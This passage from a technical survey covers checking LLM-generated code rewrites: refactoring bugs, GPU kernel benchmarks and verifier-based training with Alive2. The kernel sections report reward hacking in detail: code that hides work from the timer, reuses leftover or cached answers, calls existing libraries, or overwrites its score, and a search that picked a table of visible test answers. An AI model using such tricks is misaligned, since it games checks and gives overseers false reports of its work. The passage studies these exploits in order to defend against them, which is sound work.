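The last column doesn't show a decline, but the jobs have become much larger. If an agent had a 19% chance of breaking each function it changed, as GPT-4o did, it would get through 20 functions without an error only 1.5% of the time. GPT-5.2 got through changes to dozens of files 76% of the time. The comparison is rough, because many edits in a large refactoring are routine, the agent could run the tests and fix what it had broken, and project tests miss errors that a fuzzer would find. Even so, the error rate per edit has almost certainly fallen a lot. Scale AI has the best like-for-like evidence. On the same 30 tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 completed under 20% and Claude Opus 4.7, eight months later, completed 45%. The test results also improved.

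These studies of newer models count the rewrites that fail a check, but none of them fuzzes the rewrites that pass to see how many changed behavior, so they have no counterpart to the 7%.

### Refactoring tools make these mistakes too

The rule-based refactoring tools that code editors have offered for decades also introduce bugs. Besides their own collection of 226 bugs, Gheyi and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 77 refactoring bugs in the Eclipse editor by looking at five large Java projects. Such bugs can be hard to see even when someone points them out. When a user reported that IntelliJ IDEA had moved the list lookup outside its guard, experienced developers of the editor at first couldn't understand what had changed.

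*Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (Oliveira, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) examines Rope, a Python library that applies refactorings by rule. The researchers took 217 changes that Rope had made to a text-processing package without reporting any problem. A Python developer with ten years of experience judged that 64 of them, or 29%, altered behavior. That is close to the 26% for language models, but it isn't Rope's error rate in everyday use, because the researchers applied refactorings wherever the tool allowed, including places where a sensible programmer wouldn't. A single command produced 52 of the 64 cases. The 64 cases came from 13 separate bugs, 12 of which Rope's maintainers accepted. The researchers found no similar problems when they tried the same refactorings in three other Python editors.

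A rule-based tool makes the same mistake every time, which is an advantage because its maintainers can fix the bug once for every user. A language model may rewrite a function correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, and its developers can't fix the error by correcting a single rule.

### How the behavior changes

Dristi and Dwyer left classifying their 933 cases for later work. The bugs found in conventional tools are a good guide to what those cases could include, and a model could easily introduce any of them.

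Some changes affect *method resolution*, the rules by which a language decides which piece of code a call refers to. One of the Rope bugs involved a class like this one, slightly shortened here:

```python
class WordList(list):
    def append(self, item):
        super().append(Word(item))

    def extend(self, items):
        for item in items:
            self.append(item)
```

One Python class is a list that turns every string it receives into a Word object. Its "extend" method looks redundant because Python's lists already have one, and Rope deleted it. The program still runs, but calls to "extend" now use the built-in version, which bypasses the custom "append" and adds plain strings to the list. A language model asked to remove redundancy could well do the same. Gheyi and colleagues describe a Java case in which Eclipse moved a method to a subclass. A call inside it to the parent's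 method then went to a different parent class, and the program printed 20 instead of 10.

Other changes cause new *exceptions*, the errors that interrupt a running program. In another test, Rope moved a value out of a class into a new function and placed that function below the class. Python runs a file from top to bottom, so it reached the call before the function existed and stopped with an error. Moving code between files can also leave two modules that each need the other to load first. These errors are usually easy to catch if somebody runs the affected file. It is harder to notice when an error that used to occur no longer does, because nothing crashes.

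*Edge cases* are rare inputs that need their own treatment, such as the discount of zero. That treatment can be lost when someone merges two similar pieces of code. Scale AI lists among the common failures of agents a merged version that omits something only one of the originals did.

*Side effects* are whatever a function does besides returning a value. Suppose a program saves a batch of records and reports whether every save succeeded:

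```python
# reference program
ok = all([save(r) for r in records])

# rewrite
ok = all(save(r) for r in records)
```

The rewrite removes two brackets, as standard advice for faster Python recommends. With the brackets, Python tries to save every record and then checks the results. Without them, it stops at the first failure and skips the remaining records. Both versions return the same value on every input, so neither a test of the return value nor a fuzzer that compares only outputs can detect the difference. To catch it, someone has to include the saved records in the behavior being compared.

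### Asking a model whether two programs are equivalent

A second language model could read both versions and judge whether the behavior changed, which might catch what tests and fuzzers miss. Oliveira and colleagues found the Rope bugs this way. They showed gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, only the changed lines, asked whether the behavior was the same, and took the majority of three answers. It caught 91% of the behavior changes that the human expert had identified (about 58 of 64), and 67% of its alarms were correct, which leaves about 29 false alarms. If the model had been the acceptance check, it would have approved about 130 of Rope's edits, and 6 of those, nearly 5%, would have changed behavior. In this one setting, it did about as well as the test suites in the fuzzing study.

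GPT-5.2, a stronger model, flagged far more edits, 197 of the 217, including all 64 that the expert had judged to change behavior. Some of the other 133 flags were reasonable. Often the stated reason was that code elsewhere might depend on what had changed, for example that a subclass could override a newly created method. The expert judged only the visible lines and had not counted such risks. The expert agreed with all 20 of GPT-5.2's approvals, but a sample that small is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%.

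Other work has found a similar leaning. *EquiBench*, an early benchmark, tested 17 models with yes-or-no questions about whether 2,400 pairs of programs were equivalent. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026) used part of that benchmark and added pairs that people had written independently. OpenAI's o4-mini was nearly perfect on artificial pairs but recognized only 80% of the equivalent pairs that people had written. Several models tended to answer "not equivalent", though one small model leaned the other way. Gheyi, Ribeiro and Oliveira (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Small Language Models in Detecting Refactoring Bugs*, had already found that o3-mini-high caught 84% of faulty refactorings but correctly handled only 40% of the valid ones that editors had wrongly blocked. For a hard constraint, rejecting a valid change is better than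 accepting a faulty one because it only means missing an improvement, though a judge that rejects nearly everything is of little use.

High accuracy figures for such judges should be read with caution. Gheyi and colleagues report accuracy of 93.8% for GPT-5.4 and 80.5% for gpt-oss-20b on the 226 editor bugs. Every case is faulty, so the figures don't measure false alarms. Because 185 of the 226 are compilation errors, a judge that always answered "compilation error" would score 82%, slightly more than gpt-oss-20b.

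However, their procedure has one feature worth copying. A model that claimed a change in behavior also had to write a test to demonstrate it, and the answer counted only if the test passed on one version and failed on the other. Anyone can run such a test to check the claim, as with the counterexamples from STOKE's validator. This requirement doesn't help when the model answers that two programs are equivalent, because it then has no test to offer, and those are the answers that can let a faulty rewrite through.

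## GPU kernels rewarded for speed and checked by tests

In the Python studies, a model gained nothing from a rewrite that broke the code, but it can gain from one when the reward is for speed, as it often is for GPU kernels. A *GPU* (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does thousands of simple calculations at once, and a *kernel* is a small program that runs on it, for instance to multiply two matrices (tables of numbers). Most of an AI model's computing time goes to a few such kernels. Jaber and Jaber (2026) estimate in *AutoKernel* that matrix multiplication alone takes 60–80% of GPU time in large models, and that an expert may need weeks to tune one fast matrix multiplication kernel.

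The reference program is usually a *module* written in PyTorch, which calculates the right answer with standard kernels. An agent writes a replacement in CUDA, the programming system for Nvidia's GPUs, or in Triton, a simpler language that resembles Python. KernelBench, a widely used set of tasks, contains 250 modules: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete neural networks. Its acceptance check runs both versions on five random inputs of one fixed size and compares every number in the output:

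|new − old| ≤ a + b × |old|

Here a and b are tolerances, often 0.01 each. If the replacement passes, its reward is the speedup over the module, as in SuperCoder.

Tests need some tolerance for rounding, but a fixed tolerance can be very loose for small numbers. The softmax function, which AI models use constantly, turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. For a list of 4,096 random numbers between 0 and 1, every fraction is below 0.001, so a kernel that returned only zeros would pass at a tolerance of 0.01. A newer version of KernelBench's check uses 0.0001 for ordinary 32-bit numbers, which would catch this error.

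### Fast for the wrong reasons

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, used reinforcement learning to train a language model on KernelBench, with speedup as the reward. In their first version, 82 of the 250 kernels (33%) exploited a flaw in the timing. A GPU can process several queues of work at once, but KernelBench timed only the main queue. The generated code moved its calculations to another queue, so the clock stopped before the calculations finished. The overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold, although the calculations ran no faster.

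Training produced other shortcuts. Some kernels returned a placeholder and did the calculation only when the correctness check read it, after timing had ended. Some shrank the problem, for instance by processing fewer examples at once. Others stored an answer and returned it again whenever a new input arrived at the same memory address. In a few cases, the old answer was close enough to the correct one to fall within the check's tolerance.

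Code that runs work on a queue the timer doesn't wait for can still produce the right answer, so it falsifies the secondary goal, speed. Returning an old answer for a new input violates the hard constraint, correctness. Li, Wang and colleagues concluded that better prompts would not stop the timing exploit, and they changed the timing code to wait for every queue. They also limited each result's influence on training and had a second model examine the code after any sudden jump in reward. The finished system had an average speedup of 3.12 times and a median of 1.42 times.

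A reviewer can't reject every kernel that looks too fast, because some very large speedups are genuine. One KernelBench module uses a full matrix multiplication to multiply a diagonal matrix (zero everywhere except along its diagonal) by a second matrix. The trained model's version only scales each row of the second matrix, which gives the same result and is 64 times faster.

The company Sakana AI ran into the same problem in public. In February 2025 it announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with an evolutionary search (repeatedly varying the best programs found so far) and supposedly made kernels 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch. Lange and colleagues released an archive of kernels described as "verified" with their report, but outsiders failed to reproduce the speedups. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*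 (2025), the company admitted that its system had sometimes evaded the correctness check by exploiting how the test program handled memory. Sakana made its tests more robust and later released a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench. The accompanying paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), gives examples of kernels that pass KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

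The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a memory exploit. The reference module runs first and leaves the correct answer in memory. A kernel that computes nothing then requests space for its own output, receives the same region and returns what is already there, so the comparison finds a perfect match.

Some hacks leave the output correct. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds that appeared in training. In one, the code defines a new kernel but never runs it, and existing code computes the result. In another, the code calls the standard PyTorch kernel and then passes the result through a new one that only copies it. Both defeat the purpose of the task, which was to write a faster kernel, but a user would get the same answers as before.

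### An audit of 2,638 accepted kernels

Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, measured how many faulty kernels get past tests of this kind. They used the public training data of Dr. Kernel, a system for teaching models to write Triton kernels. The data doesn't record correctness separately, so they took a recorded speedup to mean that Dr. Kernel's own tests had accepted the kernel. They then ran ten checks of their own, comparing each kernel with the PyTorch module it was meant to replace. They excluded kernels that these checks couldn't apply to or that failed to compile on their machine, which left 2,638.

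Of these kernels, 62.1% broke the module's *contract* in at least one way. The contract is everything that a drop-in replacement has to get right, including results for inputs of other sizes, for very large or small numbers and for less precise number formats. Many of these checks need a tolerance, and someone could argue that Shah and Shrestha set it too strictly. They therefore also report that 39.5% of the kernels (1,043) failed a check that involves no tolerance, such as whether five runs on the same input give identical output. The table lists the main failures, and a kernel can appear in more than one row.

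| Failure | Kernels | Share of those tested | Depends on a tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary number where the module returns NaN or infinity | 868 | 34.2% | No |
| Wrong values on varied or extreme inputs | 608 | 23.6% | Yes |
| Failure at another input size | 420 | 18.1% | Partly |
| Running total kept at too low a precision | 352 | 13.8% | Yes |
| Different output on repeated runs | 126 | 4.9% | No |

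*NaN* ("not a number") is the value a computer produces for an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero. Most calculations that receive a NaN also return one, so the error stays visible. Suppose a module replaces negative numbers with zero. A kernel might do this by taking the larger of zero and the input, but the GPU's basic maximum instruction ignores NaN, so the kernel would return zero for a NaN input.

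| Input | PyTorch module | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 |
| NaN | NaN | 0 |

A kernel that turns NaN into zero passes the tests because the random inputs contain no NaN. The change matters most when something else goes wrong, because engineers who train a model treat NaN as a sign of a fault, and without it training can continue on corrupted numbers. Shah and Shrestha found two bugs in their own software because a NaN spread through the results.

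The 39.5% depends heavily on this one check. Without it, the share of accepted kernels that are clearly wrong falls to 8.7% (229 kernels), while the broader figure falls less sharply, from 62.1% to 42.9%. A kernel's author may never have meant to support NaN, and someone could even call it an improvement to return a number instead. Shah and Shrestha reply that the module defines the contract, so a kernel that behaves differently is not a replacement for it. The result again depends on the choice of permitted inputs, here on whether they include NaN and infinity.

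One of the accepted kernels multiplies matrices about four times as fast as the module. It saves time by reusing the same piece of memory for every result, which has the following effect when the results have the same size:

```python
first = multiply(a, b)
second = multiply(c, d)
# "first" now holds the product of c and d
```

A test that checks each result before requesting the next will miss this error, but a program that needs both results will use the wrong numbers. Another accepted kernel, which should rescale a list of numbers to a standard size, returns NaN when the input contains the value one million.

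Shah and Shrestha also ran a KernelBench-style test on all 2,638 kernels. 1,487 kernels passed the test but failed their audit, while only 14 did the reverse. With the tolerance tightened to 0.0001, 1,263 kernels still passed the test but failed the audit, so most of the problem is the choice of test inputs.

Their own checks of the audit gave more mixed results. They traced 31 of the disputed kernels by hand and found that 16 were plainly broken, 8 were wrong only under a strict tolerance, and 7 shouldn't have counted. One of those 7 was already excluded from the final figures, but the other six suggest that 62.1% is somewhat too high. Seven kernels that Shah and Shrestha wrote themselves passed every check that applied, although they had used six of them to set the tolerances.

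The results also vary with the source of the kernels. In a sample of 213 from Sakana's archive, 20.2% failed for reasons other than numerical precision. Most of those worked at only one input size, and just one gave wrong values on the audit's varied inputs. A kernel that works at only one size may be adequate for a company that uses only that size, as long as the limit is documented.

### Six checkers, and what counts as a wrong kernel

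In *KernelAudit*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) compared six existing acceptance checks on 716 kernels from seven collections. Their audit tests whether the outputs are right, whether the new code does the work itself and whether the timing covers all of the work. The audit was conclusive for 569 kernels. Among these, between 51.7% and 66.9% of the kernels that an existing check had accepted failed the audit, depending on the check.

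Most of these failures occur because the kernel leaves the work to existing code. If the task is to write a new matrix multiplication, for example, a kernel that calls the one in Nvidia's library fails the audit. To detect this, Li, Song and colleagues replace the results of suspicious library calls with random noise. If the final output changes, the kernel depended on the library. Such a kernel breaks the rules of the exercise but may return exactly what the module returns. The share of kernels with wrong outputs is therefore more relevant to a user who wants unchanged behavior. The next table gives both figures for the two main collections, one from CUDA-L1 and one from Sakana's archive.

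| Checker | Tolerance | Accepted kernels that failed the audit | Accepted kernels with evidence of wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA-Agent | 0.01 | 56.1% | 8.4% |
| MusaCoder | 0.01 | 59.3% | 8.7% |
| KernelGYM | 0.01 | 70.8% | 9.1% |
| DeepReinforce | 0.01 | 64.8% | 10.1% |
| KernelBench | 0.0001 | 69.8% | 4.1% |
| robust-kbench | 0.00001 | 69.7% | 4.0% |

The tolerance shown for KernelBench is for 32-bit numbers. The two checkers with tight tolerances let through about half as many wrong outputs as the others. Tightening the tolerance another tenfold made almost no difference, probably because the remaining errors don't show up on the inputs the checkers use. One kernel in the audit was correct the first time it ran on an input and wrong the second and third times.

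The higher figures also depend on how strictly the audit interprets the rules. Li, Song and colleagues admit that the instructions behind these two collections didn't forbid library calls altogether. Two people reviewed a sample of 120 kernels without seeing the audit's verdicts. They accepted library use if the code openly declared it, and their judgments put the failure rate on the main collections at 44–52%. The audit rejected one kernel in which a library did 99.6% of the work on the GPU, but both reviewers considered it clean.

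### Picking the fastest candidate

These figures describe kernels that a checker accepted one at a time, but an optimizing agent usually produces many candidates and keeps the fastest that passes. In AutoKernel, an agent edits a kernel, keeps the edit if the kernel passes the tests and runs at least 1% faster, and otherwise undoes it. The agent can make 300 to 400 attempts in one night.

Suppose 7% of the candidates that pass the tests are wrong, which is about the rate in Dristi and Dwyer's Python study. If wrong candidates are no faster than correct ones, the fastest is wrong 7% of the time, however many there are. But if wrong candidates are always faster, a single one among n candidates is enough to win:

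P(fastest is wrong) = 1 − (1 − 0.07)ⁿ

For 32 independent candidates this is 1 − 0.93³², or about 90%. The next table repeats the calculation for better tests and longer searches.

| Wrong among accepted candidates | Best of 1 | Best of 8 | Best of 32 | Best of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 7% | 44% | 90% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 8% | 28% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 3% | 26% |

A test suite that lets through seventy times fewer errors would still leave a one-in-four chance of a wrong winner after 300 accepted candidates.

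The truth lies between the two assumptions. If each wrong candidate were ten times as likely as each correct one to finish first, the fastest of 32 would be wrong about 39% of the time. Selecting for speed also favors the more serious errors. Ignoring NaN probably saves very little time, but skipping the calculation saves nearly all of it, and the fake speedups of 50 to 120 times would exceed those of almost any genuine kernel. In the matrix multiplication that reuses its memory, the speedup and the error have the same cause.

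In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured how results change as a search gets longer. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each spent 100 steps speeding up 43 kernels from KernelBench, seeing only how fast a kernel ran on its own. The researchers then put the kernel into a complete model and measured whether that model trained faster. The gap between the success rates on the two measures grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

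This fits the calculation, but it doesn't show that 57.8% of the kernels were wrong. Zhao and colleagues count a result as reward hacking if the kernel runs faster on its own but doesn't make the complete model faster. That includes kernels that fail inside the model and correct kernels whose gains are too small to matter. If a kernel accounts for 5% of the model's running time, making it 1.5 times faster speeds up the model by less than 2%.

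Another part of their work, in which agents wrote large programs from scratch, gives a clearer example of selection. One agent had to write a C compiler. During the search it produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It also produced a 2,900-line table of the visible tests' expected outputs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program chose the table because it had the higher visible score.

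### Making the tests harder to beat

Instructions in the prompt are the weakest protection. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), a study of agents that write kernels, includes such instructions but doesn't rely on them for enforcement. Its test program keeps the reference output in memory until the comparison is over, so a candidate kernel can't be allocated the same memory and pick up the leftover answer.

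Benchmarks can stop code from reusing stored answers by changing the inputs. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, attacked their own benchmark and made an encryption function appear 194 times faster by returning stored outputs for repeated inputs. The reference solution's genuine speedup was 38 times. They now change the inputs on every timed call and use different inputs to test correctness and speed. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a kernel benchmark, also moves its inputs to a new memory address before each timed run, so that code can't recognize an old input by its location.

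Hidden tests work on a similar principle. *CANN Bench* (2026), which covers kernels for Huawei's AI chips, has both public and hidden test cases. Mikek, Vashchilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation*, withheld the full test cases from agents that were speeding up C programs, but told them which tests they had failed and let them try again. The researchers saw no reward hacking in the agents' written reasoning. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because they looked informally, had no comparison group with visible tests, and did not train the agents on the reward. Honest mistakes remained common, and only 51% of the individual rewrites passed the tests.

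Showing the agent more tests is less reliable. Zhao and colleagues gave agents visible tests that combined several features, as the hidden tests did. The gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on a database task, but rose by 25 points on the C compiler task.

The agent's code must also have no access to the program that grades it. Before Zeng and colleagues tightened their system, a submission could pass by leaving a background process running to overwrite its score. Now the grader rebuilds the program from source in a separate environment, and the agent's code runs without permission to write the score or read the expected answers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar separation during training, along with another model that inspects every passing submission. If that model finds a successful hack, the reward is zero.

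Agents can also review their own work, but the evidence that this reduces hacking is poor. Zhao and colleagues sometimes paused the search to ask the model whether it was exploiting the benchmark, though a shortcut still earned the same score. On the kernels, the hacking rate was 78.5% without review. It was 61.5% when each step had a 15% chance of being followed by a review, but 81.6% with a 10% chance and 79.9% with a 20% chance. There is no obvious reason for reviews to help only at 15%, so the drop may be random. Reviewing after every new best score lowered the rate on kernels to 59.1%, but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm problems.

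Broader tests can catch accidental errors as well as hacks. Before measuring a kernel's speed, AutoKernel tests it on at least eight input sizes, three number formats, difficult values, and awkward sizes such as 1,023. It also runs the kernel three times on the same input. These tests take about 30 seconds of a 90-second cycle, so thorough checking need not slow the search much. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs each kernel inside the complete software that would use it. Any work hidden in another queue then either adds to the measured time or finishes too late, which makes the output wrong.

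Most of these projects describe their defenses without measuring how much each one helps, and even a dedicated audit can miss known tricks. Li, Song and colleagues planted 12 faulty kernels, and their audit caught 10. It missed one that returned an outdated stored answer and one that worked only for particular sizes. It also missed a planted kernel that hid its work in another queue.

A stricter checker accepts fewer kernels. On a fixed set of 232 tasks, Li, Song and colleagues had each checker select one kernel or none for each task. The six existing checkers selected one for 40–91% of the tasks, and 15–41% of their choices were unsafe, a label that includes kernels making forbidden library calls. The audit selected one for 27% of the tasks, and at most 3.2% of its choices were unsafe. When it selects none, the user keeps the original module. Unlike a machine-checked proof, testing cannot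 cover every input.

### Speed in whole code repositories

Other benchmarks ask agents to speed up real software projects. GSO compares an agent's changes with optimizations that expert developers made to the same code. Multi-step SWE includes 18 tasks of this kind, based on libraries such as BoringSSL, which handles encryption, and FFmpeg, which processes video. Zeng and colleagues removed the hand-tuned parts, leaving code that is correct but slow, and asked agents to speed it up again, one group of functions at a time. The output must stay identical to the last bit in 16 of the tasks and within a stated tolerance in the other two.

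The reward for each step is

reward = c × v

where c is 1 if the outputs are correct and 0 otherwise, and v is 1 if the speedup exceeds that of a reference solution and 0 otherwise. This differs from the usual kernel reward in a useful way. Beyond the threshold, more speed earns nothing, so a fake speedup of 194 times counts no more than an honest one of 40. A wrong program can still win if it gets past the correctness check, but it no longer beats every correct program that also reaches the threshold.

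An agent solves a task only if it succeeds at every step. Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 45.8% of its attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 in 34.7% and Gemini 4 Argon in 16.7%. The average for all nine models was 15.0%, and 4 of the 18 tasks were not solved by any model. An agent that preserves every output but falls short of the reference speed also scores zero, so these figures combine failures of correctness and speed.

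## LLM-VeriOpt: an automatic equivalence checker inside the reward

LLM-VeriOpt is a 2026 system that trains a language model to optimize compiler code. It rewards speed only if the rewrite passes Alive2, the translation validator for LLVM, which is a stronger check than tests.

Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed translation validation in 1998 as an alternative to proving a whole compiler correct, which takes a great deal of work and covers only that compiler. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026) describe two early validators in *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*. The 1998 validator was demonstrated on a single program and tailored to the code that one translator produced. In 2000 George Necula applied the method to gcc, comparing the program before and after each optimization. His validator needed no help from the compiler, but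 it assumed that every branch in the new code matched a branch in the old code.

Later tools checked the output of whole compilers, with mixed success. In 2013 Sewell, Myreen and Klein compared the compiled core of the seL4 operating system with its 9,500 lines of C. At gcc's first level of optimization, their tool validated every function except three with nested loops. At the second level it validated only 145 of 225 functions. Such tools may also fail to validate agents' optimizations, since people use agents to find optimizations that compilers don't attempt.

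### How Alive2 compares two functions

Nuno Lopes and colleagues presented Alive2 in 2021. It works on LLVM's *intermediate representation*, a simple language into which compilers such as clang translate a program before they produce machine code. Alive2 takes one function in two versions, before and after an optimization, and proceeds as follows:

1. If there are loops, it unrolls them, which means that it writes out the body a fixed number of times.
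2. It turns each version into a logical formula that relates inputs to results.
3. It combines the two formulas into one question: is there an input on which the new version does something that the old one forbids?
4. It passes the question to a *solver*, a program that searches for values that make a formula true.

If the solver finds such an input, Alive2 reports it as a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the new version passes. If the solver runs out of time or memory, Alive2 gives no verdict.

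In the third step, "forbids" stands for refinement, the one-way relation that CompCert also uses. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules for LLVM, which has two kinds of undefined behavior. Some operations, such as division by zero, allow the program to do anything from then on. Others only produce *poison*, a marker for a meaningless result that spreads to every calculation that uses it.

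| What the old version does | What the new version may do |
|---|---|
| Divides by zero or the like | Anything |
| Returns poison | Return any value or poison, but not divide by zero or the like |
| Returns an ordinary value | Return only that value |

For example, a function might take a whole number x between −128 and 127 and return whether x + 1 is greater than x. C treats overflow in such additions as undefined, so the compiler marks the addition as never overflowing, and if it does overflow, the result is poison. An optimizer might replace the whole function with the constant "true".

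| x | Old version | New version | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | true | true | Yes |
| 126 | true | true | Yes |
| 127 | poison | true | Yes |

The solver finds no forbidden result, so the rewrite is legal. The reverse rewrite, from "true" to the comparison, isn't legal, because at 127 it would replace an ordinary value with poison. If the addition weren't marked, 127 + 1 would wrap around to −128, the comparison would return "false", and Alive2 would report 127 as a counterexample to the original rewrite. Many processors wrap around this way, so a user of the unoptimized program may have seen "false" at 127 and will notice the change, although the compiler has broken no rule.

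According to *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026), LLVM's developers rely on Alive2 when deciding whether to accept a new optimization, because manual testing can't reliably catch such subtle errors. Alive2 also finds faults in LLVM's existing optimizations, and its results have led to numerous bug fixes.

Liao and colleagues describe three main limits of Alive2. First, some formulas are too hard for the solver. For example, dividing x by y, rounding down and multiplying by y again can never give more than x, but Alive2 failed to confirm this for 32-bit numbers in two hours. Second, it checks one number size at a time, so a proof for 32-bit numbers doesn't cover 64-bit ones. Third, it unrolls loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions and doesn't check any after that.

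### Training with the checker's verdict

In *LLM-VeriOpt*, Fang, Kang and colleagues (2026) chose a task that suits these limits. LLVM's instcombine component applies thousands of small simplifications to short groups of instructions. The researchers trained Qwen-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to do the same for one function at a time. The 34,190 training functions and 4,386 test functions came from the LLVM and gcc test suites.

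Before training, Alive2 verified 73.2% of the model's answers, but most of these were copies of the input. Only 16.4% of the answers were both verified and different from the input.

The first stage of training applied reinforcement learning directly. It produced a poor optimizer, but it also produced a large collection of failed attempts. Fang and colleagues combined each failure with Alive2's error message and instcombine's correct answer. In the second stage, the model first learned to imitate these worked corrections, then practiced with rewards. It wrote a first attempt, predicted what Alive2 would report about it, and gave a final answer. The reward for the final answer was

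r = t × (1 + a × (1 + m)) + b

Here t is 1 if the answer has the requested format, a is 1 if Alive2 proves it correct, and m is 1 if it is identical to instcombine's answer. Each is otherwise 0. The last term, b, measures similarity to instcombine's answer from 0 to 1, so that a nearly correct attempt earns more than nonsense. A wrong answer in the right format scores less than 2, a proved answer at least 2, and an exact match 4. A wrong answer therefore can't outscore a proved one, whereas in STOKE's score a fast wrong program could beat a slower correct one.

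The prediction had its own reward. The model earned 1 if it predicted that its first attempt would pass and Alive2 confirmed it. If it predicted an error and Alive2 found one, it earned 0.5, plus up to 0.5 for how closely its explanation matched Alive2's wording. If the prediction was wrong, it earned nothing. In theory, a wrong attempt with a perfect diagnosis could earn as much as a correct attempt. But predicting an error message word for word is difficult, and in practice the model increasingly got the code right the first time.

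The third stage dropped instcombine's answers and the written diagnoses, and rewarded speed:

r = 0 if Alive2 does not prove the rewrite correct or it is no faster, and otherwise r = min(1, (u − 1) ÷ (U − 1))^γ

The speedup over unoptimized code is u. U is a cap, set so that a fifth of instcombine's own speedups on the training functions exceed it, and γ is a number above 1 that favors large gains. If U were 3 and γ were 2, a rewrite that doubled the speed would earn 0.25 and one that at least tripled it would earn 1. Speed is estimated, much as in STOKE.

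| Result on the test functions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed and verified | 16.4% | 88.3% |
| Copied and verified | 56.8% | 1.5% |
| Behavior changed | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| Invalid code | 21.1% | 3.0% |
| No verdict | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The share of answers that changed behavior rose slightly, but only because the model attempted far more rewrites than before. Among the valid rewrites that differed from the input and received a verdict, the share that changed behavior fell from about 20% to about 6%. When measuring speed, Fang and colleagues assume that the compiler keeps the old code whenever Alive2 does not confirm that the new code is equivalent.

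On that basis, the model's code was 2.30 times as fast as unoptimized code, compared with 2.39 times for instcombine. The model did better than instcombine on 20.1% of functions and worse on 22.6%, with the rest tied. Choosing the better version of each function gave a 17% gain over instcombine alone. One function stored zeros in two neighboring places in memory and read them back as one number. The model replaced the whole function with "return 0", while instcombine kept the memory operations.

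The 17% probably overstates what a user would gain. Some of the model's improvements resemble ones that other parts of LLVM make in a normal optimized build, and the comparison leaves those parts out.

### Loops and undecided cases

instcombine seldom changes loops in complicated ways. Taneja, Laird and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Vectorizer*, gave GPT-4 a harder task, *vectorization*, which makes a loop process several numbers with one instruction, typically eight at a time. They used 149 short loops from a standard compiler benchmark and generated up to 100 rewrites of each. For 125 loops, at least one rewrite matched the original on random inputs. They then applied Alive2 to these, adding two techniques of their own for the cases it couldn't decide.

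| Check | Proved | Refuted | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive2 alone | 26 | 17 | 82 |
| Simplified unrolling of the original loop | 28 | 18 | 36 |
| Separate checks for each array position | 3 | 2 | 31 |
| Total | 57 | 37 | 31 |

The 57 proved rewrites are 38.2% of the 149 loops. The refutations are more worrying, because 37 of the 125 rewrites that passed the tests (30%) were wrong, and some of the undecided ones may be wrong too.

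In one of the refuted rewrites, the original loop read a number from an array called c only when a condition failed. The vectorized version read eight numbers from c every time and discarded those it didn't need. If c is too short, the vectorized version reads memory that the original did not, and may crash. The tests gave every array its full length, so they were unlikely to reveal the problem.

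Even the 57 proofs depend on simplifying assumptions. Taneja and colleagues assumed that the number of loop iterations was a multiple of the number processed at once. A vectorized loop that handles eight elements at a time and mishandles the last two of a ten-element array could still pass. They also assumed that different arrays don't overlap in memory. Suppose a loop sets each a[i] to b[i] + 1, and b starts one place before a. Each step of the original loop reads the number that the previous step has just written, while a vectorized version reads eight old numbers at once, so the results can differ. Both assumptions are reasonable for many programs, but someone has to check that they hold where the rewrite will run.

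Rejecting every undecided rewrite would discard many good ones. A language model can judge the undecided cases, but its approval is not a proof, even when combined with a pass from a bounded checker. Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, report a false-acceptance rate of 33.8% for T-LLM, which combines the two. If this is the share of faulty rewrites that were accepted, it is worse than the result for ordinary tests in the Python fuzzing study, which missed 22% of faulty rewrites. *Compiler-Runtime Co-operative Chain of Verification for LLM-Based Code Optimization* (2026) proposes using code that Alive2 can't verify, with additional checks while the program runs.

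### Whether the model learns to stay within the checker's reach

In LLM-VeriOpt's training, a correct rewrite that Alive2 can't verify earns no more credit for correctness than a wrong one. This should teach the model to make only changes that Alive2 can verify, as Fang and colleagues intend. Their choice of data has the same effect, because they kept only functions for which Alive2 could prove instcombine's own answer correct. This removed both the timeouts and instcombine's errors, so the model had no hard-to-check simplifications to imitate.

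It is unclear how strong this effect is. The share of answers without a verdict was 1.5% both before and after training, but Fang and colleagues selected the test functions the same way as the training functions, so difficult cases were rare from the start. Training certainly didn't lead the model to avoid changes, since copies of the input almost disappeared. The third-stage reward helps explain this, because a copy and a failed attempt both earn zero, so an ambitious change never earns less than a copy.

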